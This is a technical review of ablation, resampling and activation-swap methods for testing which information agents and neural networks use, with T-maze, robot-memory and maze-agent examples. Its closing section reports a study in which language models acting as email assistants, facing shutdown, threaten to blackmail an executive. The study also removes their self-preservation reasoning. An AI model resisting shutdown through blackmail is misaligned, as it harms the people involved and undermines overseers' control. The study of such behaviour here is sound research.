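*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) uses a lighter correction, which leaves the network's weights unchanged and applies a linear adjustment to its output scores when inputs are missing. For the original T-maze agent with a blank memory, the scores are 0 for each side and 1 for waiting. Subtracting 2 from the score for waiting lowers it to −1, so the agent picks a side. Some types of model may be harder to correct this way, according to the paper. In a recurrent agent, adjusting the output also doesn't remove the traces that missing inputs leave in memory.

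Testers can also check that masked training has not changed how the agent behaves when nothing is missing. Total scores are too coarse for this. Shikada and colleagues' first two policies had similar totals, but the normally trained one closed a zipper in 3 of 5 attempts and the other in none. With so few attempts the difference may be chance, but a real difference of that size would not show in the total either. Comparing actions step by step is better, though even a perfect match does not show that two agents choose their actions in the same way. Suppose two T-maze agents both walk along the wall on the cue's side, but one chooses its turn from memory and the other from its position. They act identically in every ordinary episode, but wiping the memory affects only the first.

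A third approach trains a separate network, called a surrogate, to imitate the agent from incomplete inputs. The agent itself does not change. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train a surrogate g to minimise

L = E[(π(a | s) − g(a | s_C))²]

Here s is a complete situation, s_C is the part that remains visible, and the average covers situations the agent encounters, its possible actions and random choices of what to hide. The best g averages the agent's action probabilities over all situations that share the visible part. At the T-maze junction, the original agent turns left with probability 1 in half the episodes and 0 in the other half. With its memory hidden, the surrogate's average error for a left turn is ½(1 − g)² + ½g², which is lowest at g = ½. The surrogate therefore gives a left turn probability ½, although the agent itself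 would wait if its memory were hidden.

A surrogate shows how well the visible information predicts the agent's actions, but the agent may not use that information. *FastSHAP* (2021) describes this as depending on the information a feature carries rather than on the feature's role in the calculation. If the T-maze agent chooses its turn from memory alone but also walks along the wall on the side it will turn towards, its surrogate can predict every turn from position. Hiding the memory from the surrogate then appears to make no difference, even though the agent relies on it to turn.

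The surrogate's accuracy is also hard to check. Beechey and Şimşek could calculate the correct averages for a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 53 states, and their surrogate's mean squared error fell below 0.01. That allows a typical error of nearly 0.1 in an action's probability. In the largest version, with at least 280 billion states, they could confirm only that training had settled. The remaining loss does not measure the surrogate's error, because even a perfect surrogate would still have some loss when inputs are hidden. The surrogate also needs examples from the trained agent's own play. It was less accurate when the researchers used data from earlier in the agent's training, even after they reweighted the data to compensate.

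For continuous actions, the average may be an action the agent would never take. If a robot reaches left in half of the matching situations and right in the other half, a surrogate that minimises squared error reaches straight ahead. In a closed-loop test, the surrogate might miss both targets because of the averaging, not because of the robot's own policy.

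## Choosing what to put in place of the removed information

A tester who wants to study the original agent, rather than a retrained copy or a surrogate, has to replace the removed value with another. The replacement can be a constant or a value from another episode. Researchers disagree about whether that episode should match the agent's present situation. Most of the argument comes from work on prediction models, but it applies to agents too.

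### Fixed, marginal and conditional replacement

Let X be the information to remove and Z everything the tester leaves in place, with current values x and z. The intact agent takes action a with probability π(a | x, z). Each kind of replacement gives a different expected probability:

Fixed: π(a | c, z)

Marginal: E[π(a | X′, z)], with X′ drawn from p(X)

Conditional: E[π(a | X′, z)], with X′ drawn from p(X | Z = z)

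Here c is a constant, such as zero or an average. Marginal replacement draws X′ from any episode, regardless of the present situation. Conditional replacement draws it only from situations where everything left in place also has the value z. If X and Z are independent, the two give the same result.

A constant may be a value that never occurs in training. Marginal replacement avoids this because X′ and z both occurred, but they may never have occurred together. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that receives a person's sex and whether they are pregnant. Shuffling the pregnancy column means testing the model on pregnant men.

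Conditional replacement produces only combinations that have occurred, since the donor's situation already contains z. However, it can put the removed information back, because the replacement carries whatever information Z carries about X. It therefore fails Li and Janson's condition for a total ablation, which requires the replacement to be independent of the original value.

### Donor memories for the wall-following agent

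The wall-following T-maze agent shows both problems. At the junction, it turns according to the sign of h + p, where h is its memory and p is its position, and it guesses if the sum is zero. Suppose a tester replaces h at the junction with the memory from a donor episode.

A random donor had the same cue half the time, in which case nothing changes. Otherwise, the memory contradicts the position and the agent guesses, so overall success is 75%. Training never paired a memory of one side with a position on the other, so it never shaped how the agent responds to this conflict. Another network might wait, follow its memory or follow its position, and still act identically to this one in every ordinary episode.

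If the tester instead matches donors on position, every donor will have walked along the same wall and had the same cue. The replacement will then be identical to the original, so swapping it in will have no effect.

| What the agent does if memory and position conflict | Random donor | Donor matched on position |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 75% | 100% |
| Waits | 50% | 100% |
| Follows its memory | 50% | 100% |
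| Follows its position | 100% | 100% |

Neither kind of donor shows which route the agent uses. With random donors, a score of 50% could mean that the agent uses only its memory to decide where to turn, or that a conflict stops it from acting. With matched donors, an agent that reads only its memory gets the same score as one that never reads it.

The tester can learn more by recording which way the agent turns. The tester could move the agent to the other wall and leave its memory alone, much as Carvalho and Nolfi moved their robots. A turn to the cue's side would then mean memory outweighs position, and a turn to the new wall's side would mean position outweighs memory. The outweighed signal may still contribute in ordinary play, where the two agree. If the agent waits, the tester learns little, because the combination of memory and position is still unfamiliar to the agent.

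Experimenters can also swap the memory earlier, just after the cue, when the agent is still in the middle of the corridor in every episode. Both memories normally occur at that position, so a matched donor can carry the opposite cue. After the swap, the agent walks along the other wall and reaches the junction with its memory and position in agreement. If it then turns to the donor's side, its memory controlled the outcome, and no unfamiliar combination of memory and position occurred.

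The early swap measures the total effect of the memory, so it does not show whether the agent reads its memory or its position at the junction. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) divides a feature's total effect on a model's prediction into a direct effect and an indirect effect that works by changing other features. Measuring the memory's direct effect means changing the memory while holding the position fixed, which in this maze always creates a conflict between the two.

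Ordinary play may already include some conflicts between position and memory. Suppose an obstacle pushes the agent to the wrong wall in 10% of training episodes. Then 10% of the donors at each wall remember the opposite cue, and both combinations of wall and memory occur in training. With donors matched by wall, the success of an agent that turns by memory would fall from 100% to 82%, because the donor's memory agrees with the agent's own in 0.9² + 0.1² of cases. An agent that turns by position would stay at 90%. Searching the recordings for natural mismatches is therefore worthwhile before creating artificial ones.

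### The case for marginal replacement

Much of the dispute concerns Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a result among the participants. To apply it to a model, the tester reveals the input features one at a time and notes how much each one changes the expected output. The Shapley value of feature i is its average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average over orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

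Here S is the set of features revealed before i, and v(S) is the expected output when only those features are known. Calculating v(S) requires a replacement for every other feature, so the choice of replacement affects the result.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give a simple example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Two features are always equal, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. A program outputs the first and never reads the second. When both are 1, the expected output is ½ before either is revealed. Under conditional replacement, revealing either feature raises it to 1, because each determines the other, so the two share the increase of ½ equally and each gets a credit of ¼. Under marginal replacement, the first feature gets the full ½ and the second gets nothing.

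Janzing and colleagues think it is wrong to draw the removed inputs from their distribution conditional on the kept ones, because they regard importance as a causal question about the program. They distinguish a real property of an object from the number that enters the program. The properties may be linked in the world, but a tester can set the numbers independently. The effect of setting some inputs is therefore the output averaged over the usual distribution of the others, without matching them to the values that were set. Calculating it requires only one causal fact, that the inputs determine the output.

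This suits the question of what happens inside a network. In the T-maze, memory and position agree because of how the agent walked, not because of the calculation at the junction. If that calculation uses only the memory, none of the turn should be attributed to the position.

The replaced inputs should keep their usual relationships with each other. If a hidden state has 64 numbers, for example, all 64 should come from the same donor episode, because taking each number from a different episode would create many more unfamiliar combinations.

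The experiments by Janzing and colleagues provide less support than the argument. They used models that output a weighted sum of their features, and defined the correct credit for feature j as its weight times its distance from its average, αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]). Marginal replacement came closer to this than conditional replacement on simulated data and on smartphone sensor data. But exact marginal replacement always gives that formula for a weighted sum, so the test mostly restates the argument. A weighted sum also follows the same rule for every input, so these experiments could not detect problems with unfamiliar combinations of features.

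### The case for conditional replacement

Hooker and Mentch looked for such problems in more flexible models. They generated data from a known formula with ten features, then measured each feature's importance by how much shuffling its values worsened the predictions. When the features were independent, random forests (which average many decision trees), neural networks and linear models ranked them in the same order. The researchers then gave the first two features a correlation parameter of 0.9. The linear models still ranked them correctly, but the forests and neural networks placed them above three other features with the same true weight.

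They attribute this to extrapolation. In a simpler test, the outcome depended only on one feature, x₁, and a second feature, x₂, was correlated with it. The training data lay near the diagonal of a square, but shuffling spread the test points over the whole square. In the corners with no training data, the forest's predictions also varied with x₂, so an irrelevant feature looked important.

Marginal replacement correctly shows that the forest responds to x₂ in those corners, but the corners hardly ever matter in ordinary use, and what a model does there depends more on the learning method than on the data. Hase and colleagues similarly argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that people expect an explanation to describe what a model learned from its data, but the response to an unfamiliar input also reflects accidents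 such as the random starting weights.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where replacing features sometimes created the pattern the model was meant to detect. The model had to find outliers among examples with 20 features. In normal examples, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden bit, while in outliers the first five read the opposite value. A correct explanation should therefore give those five features the most credit. Marginal replacement mixed readings from different examples, which made normal examples look like outliers. Its explanations were wrong in about a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional replacement made far fewer errors.

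Frye and colleagues also show that marginal replacement can miss information about a feature that a network gets from other inputs. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to ignore the input for sex. Its predictions stayed the same for 98.5% of people, but marginal replacement now gave sex no credit. Conditional replacement gave similar explanations for both networks. The marginal result correctly shows that the fine-tuned network ignores the input for sex, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether the predictions still reflected a person's sex.

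Conditional replacement runs a model only on combinations that occur, so it must give the same explanation for any two models that agree on all of them. This is why matched donors cannot distinguish the four agents in the T-maze. It is an advantage if only ordinary behaviour matters.

If a model predicts as well as possible, conditional replacement also shows how well any model could predict from the remaining features. Frye and colleagues checked this on a survey of drug use with ten yes-or-no features. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 combinations of features, and the credits agreed with those from conditional replacement in a single model. For a prediction task, the method can therefore approximate task need without retraining. It is less reliable for agents, because an agent without the information can do things that the original never does, such as walking back to look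 at the cue.

Some researchers still argue against marginal replacement. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes several alternatives that reduce or eliminate extrapolation. One uses knockoffs, artificial copies of features that preserve their relationships with the other features.

### Matching the replacement to the question

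Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither marginal nor conditional replacement is right in general. Marginal replacement is true to the model because it credits only the inputs the model uses, while conditional replacement also credits inputs that carry the same information, which makes it true to the data.

They illustrate the first aim with a model that predicts whether loan applicants will default. An applicant wants to know which changes would lower the predicted risk. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal and by conditional Shapley value, then set the features to their average values one by one in each order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking gave credit to features that had little or no effect on the model's output.

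For the second aim, they used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A biologist wants to find those 40 genes, regardless of which ones a particular model uses. The model tended to rely on one gene from each group of correlated genes. Conditional replacement spread the credit across the group, and its ranking identified more of the 40.

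This settles part of the dispute, because the two sides often answer different questions. But both of these models were linear, so they would not behave erratically on unfamiliar combinations of input values. A neural network might, and an explanation that is true to the network also reflects responses that training never shaped. A tester who asks what information an agent's network uses therefore still has to deal with the extrapolation problem.

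In removal tests on agents, a change in action under conditional replacement is strong evidence of content use, because every combination was ordinary. If the action doesn't change, the information may simply be available elsewhere. Under marginal replacement, an unchanged action is the stronger result. The random donors include all the matched ones, so an agent whose action stays the same for every donor makes no content use of the information at that step. A change is ambiguous, because it may come from a combination that never occurs.

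A tester can run both and then examine the donors that changed the action. An artefact is less likely if those donors come from situations close to the present one. A detector like those of Mittag and colleagues could also flag the most unusual combinations, although an unusual input does not always disrupt an agent.

### Shapley values for agents

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, mainly use conditional replacement. For a state s in which only the features C are known, they define the probability of action a as

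π̃(a | s_C) = Σ p^π(s′ | s_C) π(a | s′)

The sum covers every non-terminal state s′ that shares the known features. The weight p^π(s′ | s_C) is the probability that an agent following its usual policy is in s′, given those features. Every term uses the agent's action in a complete state from its own play, so the agent never receives a spliced input.

The weights matter when the known features fit more than one state. In one small grid world, knowing only the y-coordinate leaves two possible squares. The agent goes east from the first and north from the second, and it visits the second twice as often, so the averaged policy goes north with probability 2/3 and east with probability 1/3. An agent with the same policy but different starting points would have different weights, and so a different explanation.

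Beechey and colleagues decided against retraining and placeholder values, partly because a retrained policy may not resemble the original, especially if the original was not optimal. Marginal replacement can produce impossible states, and they consider the agent's response to such states uninterpretable. They accept that marginal replacement gives no credit to unused features, but doubt that this is much of an advantage because neural networks tend to use every input to some degree. A perfect surrogate would also learn their averaged policy.

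One of their examples is a self-driving car that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction points right and gives 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and gives 2 miles. The car follows the arrows and ignores the distances, but each distance appears with only one arrow, so either feature identifies the junction. Conditional replacement gives the arrow and the distance a credit of 0.25 each for the right turn at the first junction. Marginal replacement would give the arrow 0.5 and the distance 0, but only by showing the car signs that do not exist, such as a right arrow with 2 miles.

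Likewise, in the wall-following T-maze, memory and position would get equal credit for the turn if the average covered only visits to the junction, regardless of which one the agent reads. Beechey and colleagues warn that these values describe statistical contributions, not the agent's internal reasoning.

The framework also measures a feature's effect on reward separately from its effect on behaviour. For reward, the agent acts on partial information whenever it visits the state in question and follows its normal policy everywhere else. In the road example, the car loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 for reaching the destination. Both turns at the first junction lead to routes of equal length, so the sign there affects the car's behaviour but not its reward. At the second junction, a wrong turn ends the trip. The expected reward is 9 with the sign and 4 without it, and the difference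 is split equally between the arrow and the distance, at 2.5 points each.

This measures the value of information at one state. It does not predict what happens if the agent loses the information for a whole episode, as it does in most closed-loop tests. Such a loss may also take the agent to places it doesn't normally visit, where there are no matching states to average over.

### Finding or generating a match

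Conditional replacement takes values from recorded situations that match everything left in place. Such matches are hard to find when observations are images or continuous measurements. If every recorded situation is unique, the only exact match is the situation itself, and the replacement changes nothing. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) reports that Shapley values based on conditional averages are highly sensitive to sparse data and can be counterintuitive.

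One solution is to accept approximate matches and weight them by closeness. In their sensor experiment, Janzing and colleagues used a method that gives a donor at distance d the weight

w = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d takes account of how much the features normally vary. With σ² at 0.1, a donor at distance 0.5 gets a weight of 0.29 and one at distance 1 gets 0.007. The choice of σ largely determines the result. A very large σ weights all donors equally, which amounts to marginal replacement, while a very small one leaves only near-copies of the present situation. Repeating the test with several values would show whether the conclusion depends on this choice.

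Beechey and Şimşek found a faster way to use matching states when exact matches exist. In their smallest version of Mastermind, they drew a single matching state at each training update instead of first training a surrogate. This was about as accurate as using the exact averages and halved the total training time. They expect continuous states to be harder, since even a large store of experience covers them only sparsely, and suggest learning a model of the states instead.

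Frye and colleagues built a model of this kind to generate the missing values. An encoder network compresses each complete example into a few numbers, and a decoder turns those numbers back into features. A second encoder learns to predict a distribution over the same numbers from only the visible features. To fill a gap, the tester draws a set of numbers from this distribution and decodes them. The tester repeats this many times and averages the outputs of the model being tested over the different fillings.

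They compared this with marginal replacement and with a surrogate trained to predict the model's output from the visible features. The table shows the mean squared difference between each method's estimate and the model's output on the complete example. As with the surrogates described earlier, even a perfect method would have some error.

| Data | Marginal replacement | Generated values | Surrogate | Lowest possible |
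|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Shellfish measurements | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | Unknown |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | Unknown |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | Unknown |

Generated values were better than marginal replacement on all four datasets, but on the drug data they closed only about half the gap to the lowest possible error. The surrogate closed nearly all of it, partly because its training minimises this same error. But a generator can be used with any model that takes the same data, and it lets the tester run the original network on the filled input, which a surrogate does not.

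The decoder in this study drew each feature separately from the few compressed numbers, so it could lose finer relationships between the missing features. A generator may also blend several possibilities into a value that never occurs. If a T-maze memory is always +1 or −1, a blend would be close to 0, and the original T-maze agent waits forever when its memory is 0. Using a memory recorded in a real episode avoids this problem.

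A very accurate generator can cause the opposite problem by restoring the removed information. If it can infer the cue from the wall the agent is following, it fills in the correct memory, and an agent that depends entirely on its memory still turns correctly. Cai and colleagues object more generally that testers who use generative models can't precisely control what a removal changes. A tester can recover some of that control by training a separate classifier to predict the removed information from the filled-in values. If the classifier can identify the original cue, the removal has failed, and an unchanged score doesn't show whether the agent used the cue.

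## Swapping memories and activations between episodes

Swapping in memory from another episode replaces information, whereas zeroing only removes it, so a tester can predict what the agent should do next if it uses its memory. Park and colleagues judged their swap by its effect on success, but a tester can also check whether the agent's action matches the new memory.

### Running a swap

Suppose a robot sees a coloured cube, which then disappears. Five cubes of different colours appear in a random arrangement, and the robot has to touch the one that matches. A swap test of its memory goes as follows:

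1. Run the robot through ordinary episodes, saving its memory at every step and noting the cue colour.
2. Choose a recipient episode and stop it at the step where the robot must pick a cube.
3. Find donor episodes of the same task with other cue colours, and take their memories from the same step.
4. Load a donor's memory into the robot, keeping the recipient's observation. If the policy uses random numbers to generate actions, reuse the same ones.
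5. Record which cube the robot reaches for, and compare it with the donor's cue and the original cue.
6. Repeat the test with donors that had the same cue as the recipient.

The last step is a control in which the donor and recipient have the same cue. Their memories still differ, because the two robots saw different arrangements and moved differently. If this swap also changes the action, something other than the cue is responsible.

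Taking the donor's memory from the same time step roughly matches the two episodes' progress through the task. This can fail if episodes run at different speeds. At step 20, one robot may be holding its cube while another is still reaching for its own, and a memory of reaching could make the first robot open its gripper. In such tasks, matching episodes by event, such as the moment of the grasp, is better.

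A lower score after a swap could come from lost information or from an unfamiliar input. Checking which cube the robot reaches for helps to tell these apart. If the swap only confuses the robot and it picks a cube at random, it reaches the donor's colour 20% of the time. Suppose there are four donors, one for each other colour, and the observation is the same every time. A robot that falls back on a fixed choice, such as the nearest cube, then matches at most one of the four donors. To match all four, the robot has to act on what the memory contains.

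The test is weaker when the agent has only two options. In the T-maze, an agent that responded to any strange memory by turning the other way would appear to follow the donor every time.

### Colour swaps in T4CT

Na and colleagues ran this test on two robot policies with the same pretrained network, training data and type of fast-weight memory. The comparison policy was trained in the standard way, with the memory as one more input to the part of the network that generates movements. Their own system, T4CT, had an extra training task.

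They used 78 recorded moments at which all five cubes had come into view. At each, they tested the policy with its own memory and with memories from four other episodes, one for each of the other colours, giving 312 swaps. They generated 16 actions for each memory. They compared each action's total movement over eight steps with the movement needed to reach each cube to decide which cube it was heading for. This rule identified the right cube in 96% of the demonstrations, so even a perfect policy might not score much higher.

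| Measurement | Comparison policy | T4CT |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that reach the cued cube, with the policy's own memory | 39% | 96% |
| Actions that reach the donor's cube after a swap | 16% | 95% |
| Targets that change when only the memory changes | 11% | 99% |
| Targets that change when only the random noise changes | 56% | 1% |

A probe could read the cue from the comparison policy's memory with 97% accuracy, so the memory contained the cue, but the cue had little effect on the choice. With its own memory, the policy reached a wrong cube in 61% of cases, or about 15% for each of the four wrong colours. It would therefore have reached the donor's colour about 15% of the time even if the swap had done nothing, so the 16% does not mean that the policy sometimes followed the donor.

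The policy's 39% with its own memory is still well above chance. Since changing the memory hardly changed the target, most of this advantage probably came from something other than the memory. The test replayed recorded demonstrations, so the policy may have recognised arrangements from its training. In new episodes, it completed this task only 8% of the time.

T4CT followed a donor's memory almost as often as its own, so the swap did little damage at this step beyond changing the cue. An off-distribution artefact therefore can't explain the result. Na and colleagues also checked whether unreadable memories or hesitant movements caused the comparison policy's poor result. Its movements were as long as the demonstrated ones, and it still followed only 16% of donors when the researchers kept just the memories with the clearest cues.

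In the noise control, where only the noise changed, the comparison policy's target changed in 56% of cases, compared with 80% for two random choices among five cubes. A tester should therefore reuse the same random numbers when swapping memories. Otherwise the noise would change the target in many cases, and the tester might attribute those changes to the memory.

The reason for the comparison policy's behaviour lies in its training. Both policies generate movements by flow matching, which starts from random noise and refines it in several steps. During training, the network receives a mixture of a demonstrated movement a and noise ε,

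x = (1 − τ)a + τε

and learns the correction that leads from the noise to the movement. The value of τ varies between 0 and 1. At τ = 0.5, the mixture alone reveals the target cube 81% of the time, so the network can often do well without using its memory. In normal use it starts from pure noise, which contains no such hint, and the noise then largely determines which cube it reaches for.

T4CT's extra task is to predict the movement from the current observation and the memory, without seeing the mixture. The refinement then starts close to this prediction. On the colour task, T4CT succeeded in 96% of episodes, compared with 20% without the extra task. It still succeeded in 96% when the researchers kept the extra task but started the refinement from pure noise, so the policy learned to act on its memory from the extra task itself.

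They also swapped memories on a real two-armed robot. The robot saw a red cube, which they then covered with a cup, and it later had to pick the matching cube from four colours. While the cube was covered, they loaded a memory of each of the other three colours and tested each one with three draws of noise. T4CT picked the newly loaded colour in all 9 runs, and the comparison policy did so in 2, about as many as random picks would give. The nine T4CT runs are not fully independent, because the noise hardly affects its choice. They amount to roughly three separate tests, and random picks would pass all three about once in 64 attempts.

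The resets described earlier lowered T4CT's average success on one benchmark from 85.6% to 33.2%, close to the 36.0% of the policy trained without memory. But in one task, where the robot pushes a cube to a goal and then back to where it started, the policy with resets succeeded in 54% of 50 episodes, compared with 86% for the policy trained without memory. Lost information can't explain this 32-point difference. On the colour task, the policy with resets did no worse than the one trained without memory, so there is no sign of an artefact there.

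The timing of a swap matters because the moving arm reveals its target within two frames of the cubes appearing. If the tester swaps the memory after that, the robot has a memory of blue while its arm is already moving towards red. If the arm continues to red, the original memory may still have determined which cube it set off towards. Other tasks in the benchmark have the same short window. Across seven tasks, the robot's state at the first moving frame explained at least 82% of the variation in where its hand ended up.

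This also means that the policy can fit most training examples with little use of its memory. Na and colleagues tried weighting the frames where the choice happens twenty times as heavily and using only very noisy mixtures. The comparison policy still followed a donor in only 21 to 22% of cases, although a probe could read the cue with at least 98% accuracy.

### Swapping parts of a network

Researchers use similar replacements to study individual parts of a network, such as one layer's output. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with its value on another randomly chosen input, so this is marginal replacement inside the network.

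A random donor changes many things at once, so testers often use a matched donor instead. In the task where GPT-2-small names the recipient of a gift, the matched donor is the same sentence with different names. Li and Janson compared this method with their best constant, which they call optimal ablation. For the median component, the best constant did 88.9% as much damage as a matched donor, but only 17.7% as much as a random one. A matched donor preserves the sentence's structure, so it removes less information than a random donor. The best constant removes all of that information, yet does slightly less damage than the matched donor. This suggests that much of the damage from random donors comes from information that conflicts with the rest of the sentence.

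It may seem surprising that no random replacement can beat the best constant. Let g(a) be the average damage when a constant a replaces the part's output on every input. If A is a random replacement that does not depend on the input, its average damage is

E[g(A)] ≥ min g(a)

because an average can't be lower than its smallest term. Li and Janson find a good constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it step by step to reduce the damage. A constant has no donor to follow, though, so optimal ablation can measure how much a part matters without showing how its content directs the output.

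In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) propose causal scrubbing as a way to test explanations of a network. If an explanation is right, certain internal values can be swapped between inputs without changing the network's behaviour. The tester swaps those values and checks whether the behaviour changes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts on the method, applies it to a small language model that continues repeated patterns and to a model that checks whether brackets are balanced.

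In the T-maze, a possible explanation is that only the cue stored in the hidden state affects the turn. If so, swapping hidden states at the junction between any two episodes with the same cue should not change the agent's success. If success falls, either the explanation leaves something out or the swap has created an unfamiliar combination. An artefact can therefore make a correct explanation look wrong. A vague explanation can also pass too easily, because it permits few swaps to test.

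### Goal-tracking channels in a maze agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, used swaps on an agent that navigates mazes to find cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When they placed it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. The researchers found 11 channels that were active at the cheese's location. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in another maze, then checked which move the agent preferred at a square where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged.

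Across 200 mazes, the preferred move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the donor maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place, which is the control from step 6. The 29-point difference is good evidence that the channels affect the agent through the location of the cheese. Mini and colleagues suggest that the 11% arises because the channels also carry a little other information. It may also arise because the replacement channels came from a maze with different walls and conflicted with the 117 channels that remained.

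The 40% may understate how often the agent used the location, because the same move can be right for two cheese locations and the agent sometimes ignores the cheese anyway. In the examples shown, it ignored the new location when the cheese in the donor maze was far from the corner, just as it often ignores real cheese far from the corner.

Redundancy may also have limited the effect. In another experiment, the researchers removed the cheese from the maze and raised the activity in the channels at a chosen square. They measured how readily the agent walked there by averaging its move probabilities along the path. The score over all squares was 0.647 when they changed one value in a single channel and 0.695 when they changed one value in each of the 11 channels. Placing real cheese at the square worked better than either, so the network probably has other routes for the same information. Swapping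 only the known channels would leave those routes intact and lead a tester to underestimate how much the agent uses the cheese's location.

### Unfamiliar activations

Every value in a resampled activation occurred in some real episode, but the combination may be new. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the ordinary values of two neurons fill a disc of radius r, and one episode produces the point (r, 0) while another produces (0, r). Taking the first neuron's value from the first episode and the second neuron's from the second gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that such points exist for any shape of region except a box lined up with the axes, where the neurons' values can vary independently.

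This is another reason to take a whole memory from one donor, although it may still conflict with the observation.

Grant and colleagues found that three common ways of changing a language model's internal activity all moved it away from its ordinary distribution. They distinguish harmless changes, which don't affect the computation being studied, from pernicious ones, which activate a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that is inactive in ordinary use.

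They constructed a small network to show how this can mislead. Its input is four numbers, and it chooses class A if any of its three internal units is active. The third unit outputs

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Typical inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The third unit is silent for all four. A researcher might try to turn B into A by adding the mean A input minus the mean B input, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes the first B input to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network classifies it as A, as predicted. But the first two units are silent and the third outputs 0.5, so the network reaches this answer in a way it never does on ordinary A inputs.

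An action in the predicted direction therefore does not fully prove that the agent used its normal mechanism. A coincidental match is less plausible in a test like T4CT's, where each observation has several donors that each predict a different target, because a hidden pathway would have to produce the right target for every donor.

A common precaution is to check how far the altered activations lie from ordinary ones. The tool *reward-lens* (2026) flags values that are far from the average relative to their normal variation, and treats a flagged change as suspicious if it has a sizeable effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its altered activations stayed within the normal range in direction and size. It also found similar shifts at all the positions it altered, but an effect at only one. This is stronger evidence against general disruption than the range check,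 because general disruption should have effects at the other positions too.

Distance from ordinary activity can, on its own, be a poor guide to whether an intervention worked for the right reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. In a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", two measures of distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at detecting those interventions, where 0.5 is chance, because the interventions tended to lie closer to ordinary activity than the genuine ones.

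Liu and Chen then checked later parts of the network by restricting each later neuron to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measuring how much of the model's preference disappeared. This worked well when a pathway had pushed neurons outside their ranges, but it was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. An unusual combination is also the likely problem when an agent's memory and observation are each ordinary but contradict each other.

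In the unmodified models, the researchers replaced the whole activation at one position with the activation from a matched prompt. None of the successful swaps relied substantially on out-of-range activity. In the models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80 to 94% of the swaps that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6% when they stayed within them. The result for the unmodified models is therefore reassuring about extreme values but provides almost no evidence about unusual combinations of in-range values.

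They also tested a method that searches for the direction in a network's activity that best changes the answer. When the planted pathways pushed neurons outside their ranges, 81 to 100% of the method's successes on the pronoun task depended on those pathways. Swapping a recorded memory involves no such search, which is one reason to prefer it.

### Editing and regenerating text

Language-model agents often keep their working memory as text, such as notes or the reasoning they write before acting. A tester can delete or rewrite a passage, but the result may be text the model would not have written. One precaution is to keep the expected format. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and a phrase that introduces the answer, to match the examples in the prompt.

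*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that models can recover from an edit and still answer accurately, but with much longer reasoning. Inserting random text or characters often lengthened the reasoning by more than 50%, while paraphrasing shortened it by about 60% for most models. A tester who records only whether the answer is right would miss these changes, just as one who counts only correct turns in the T-maze would miss a detour back to the cue.

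Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, propose regenerating the text instead. The model continues its own reasoning many times from the same point, and the tester selects continuations with the desired meaning, so the new sentence fits what came before. The researchers compared this method with inserting handwritten sentences, sentences from other models, and sentences the same model had written in other runs.

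Their main test was a scenario in which a model acting as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The models sometimes threaten to expose him. The researchers added sentences that might discourage this by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern, among other things. Inserted sentences had an average effect close to zero, while regenerated ones had larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

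Unfamiliar text can therefore hide reliance rather than exaggerate it, because the model ignores the text or soon overrides it. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the nearby reasoning in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for regenerated ones. But both kinds changed the model's immediate plan about equally often (64.7% and 67.4%), so the ignored sentences may not fully explain the difference in outcomes. The regenerated sentences may also have contained more specific arguments.

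Deleting a sentence may fail because the model writes the same thing again later. Macar and colleagues therefore regenerated the text repeatedly until the idea no longer appeared, and counted the attempts. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the decision. Plans to use the affair were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect.

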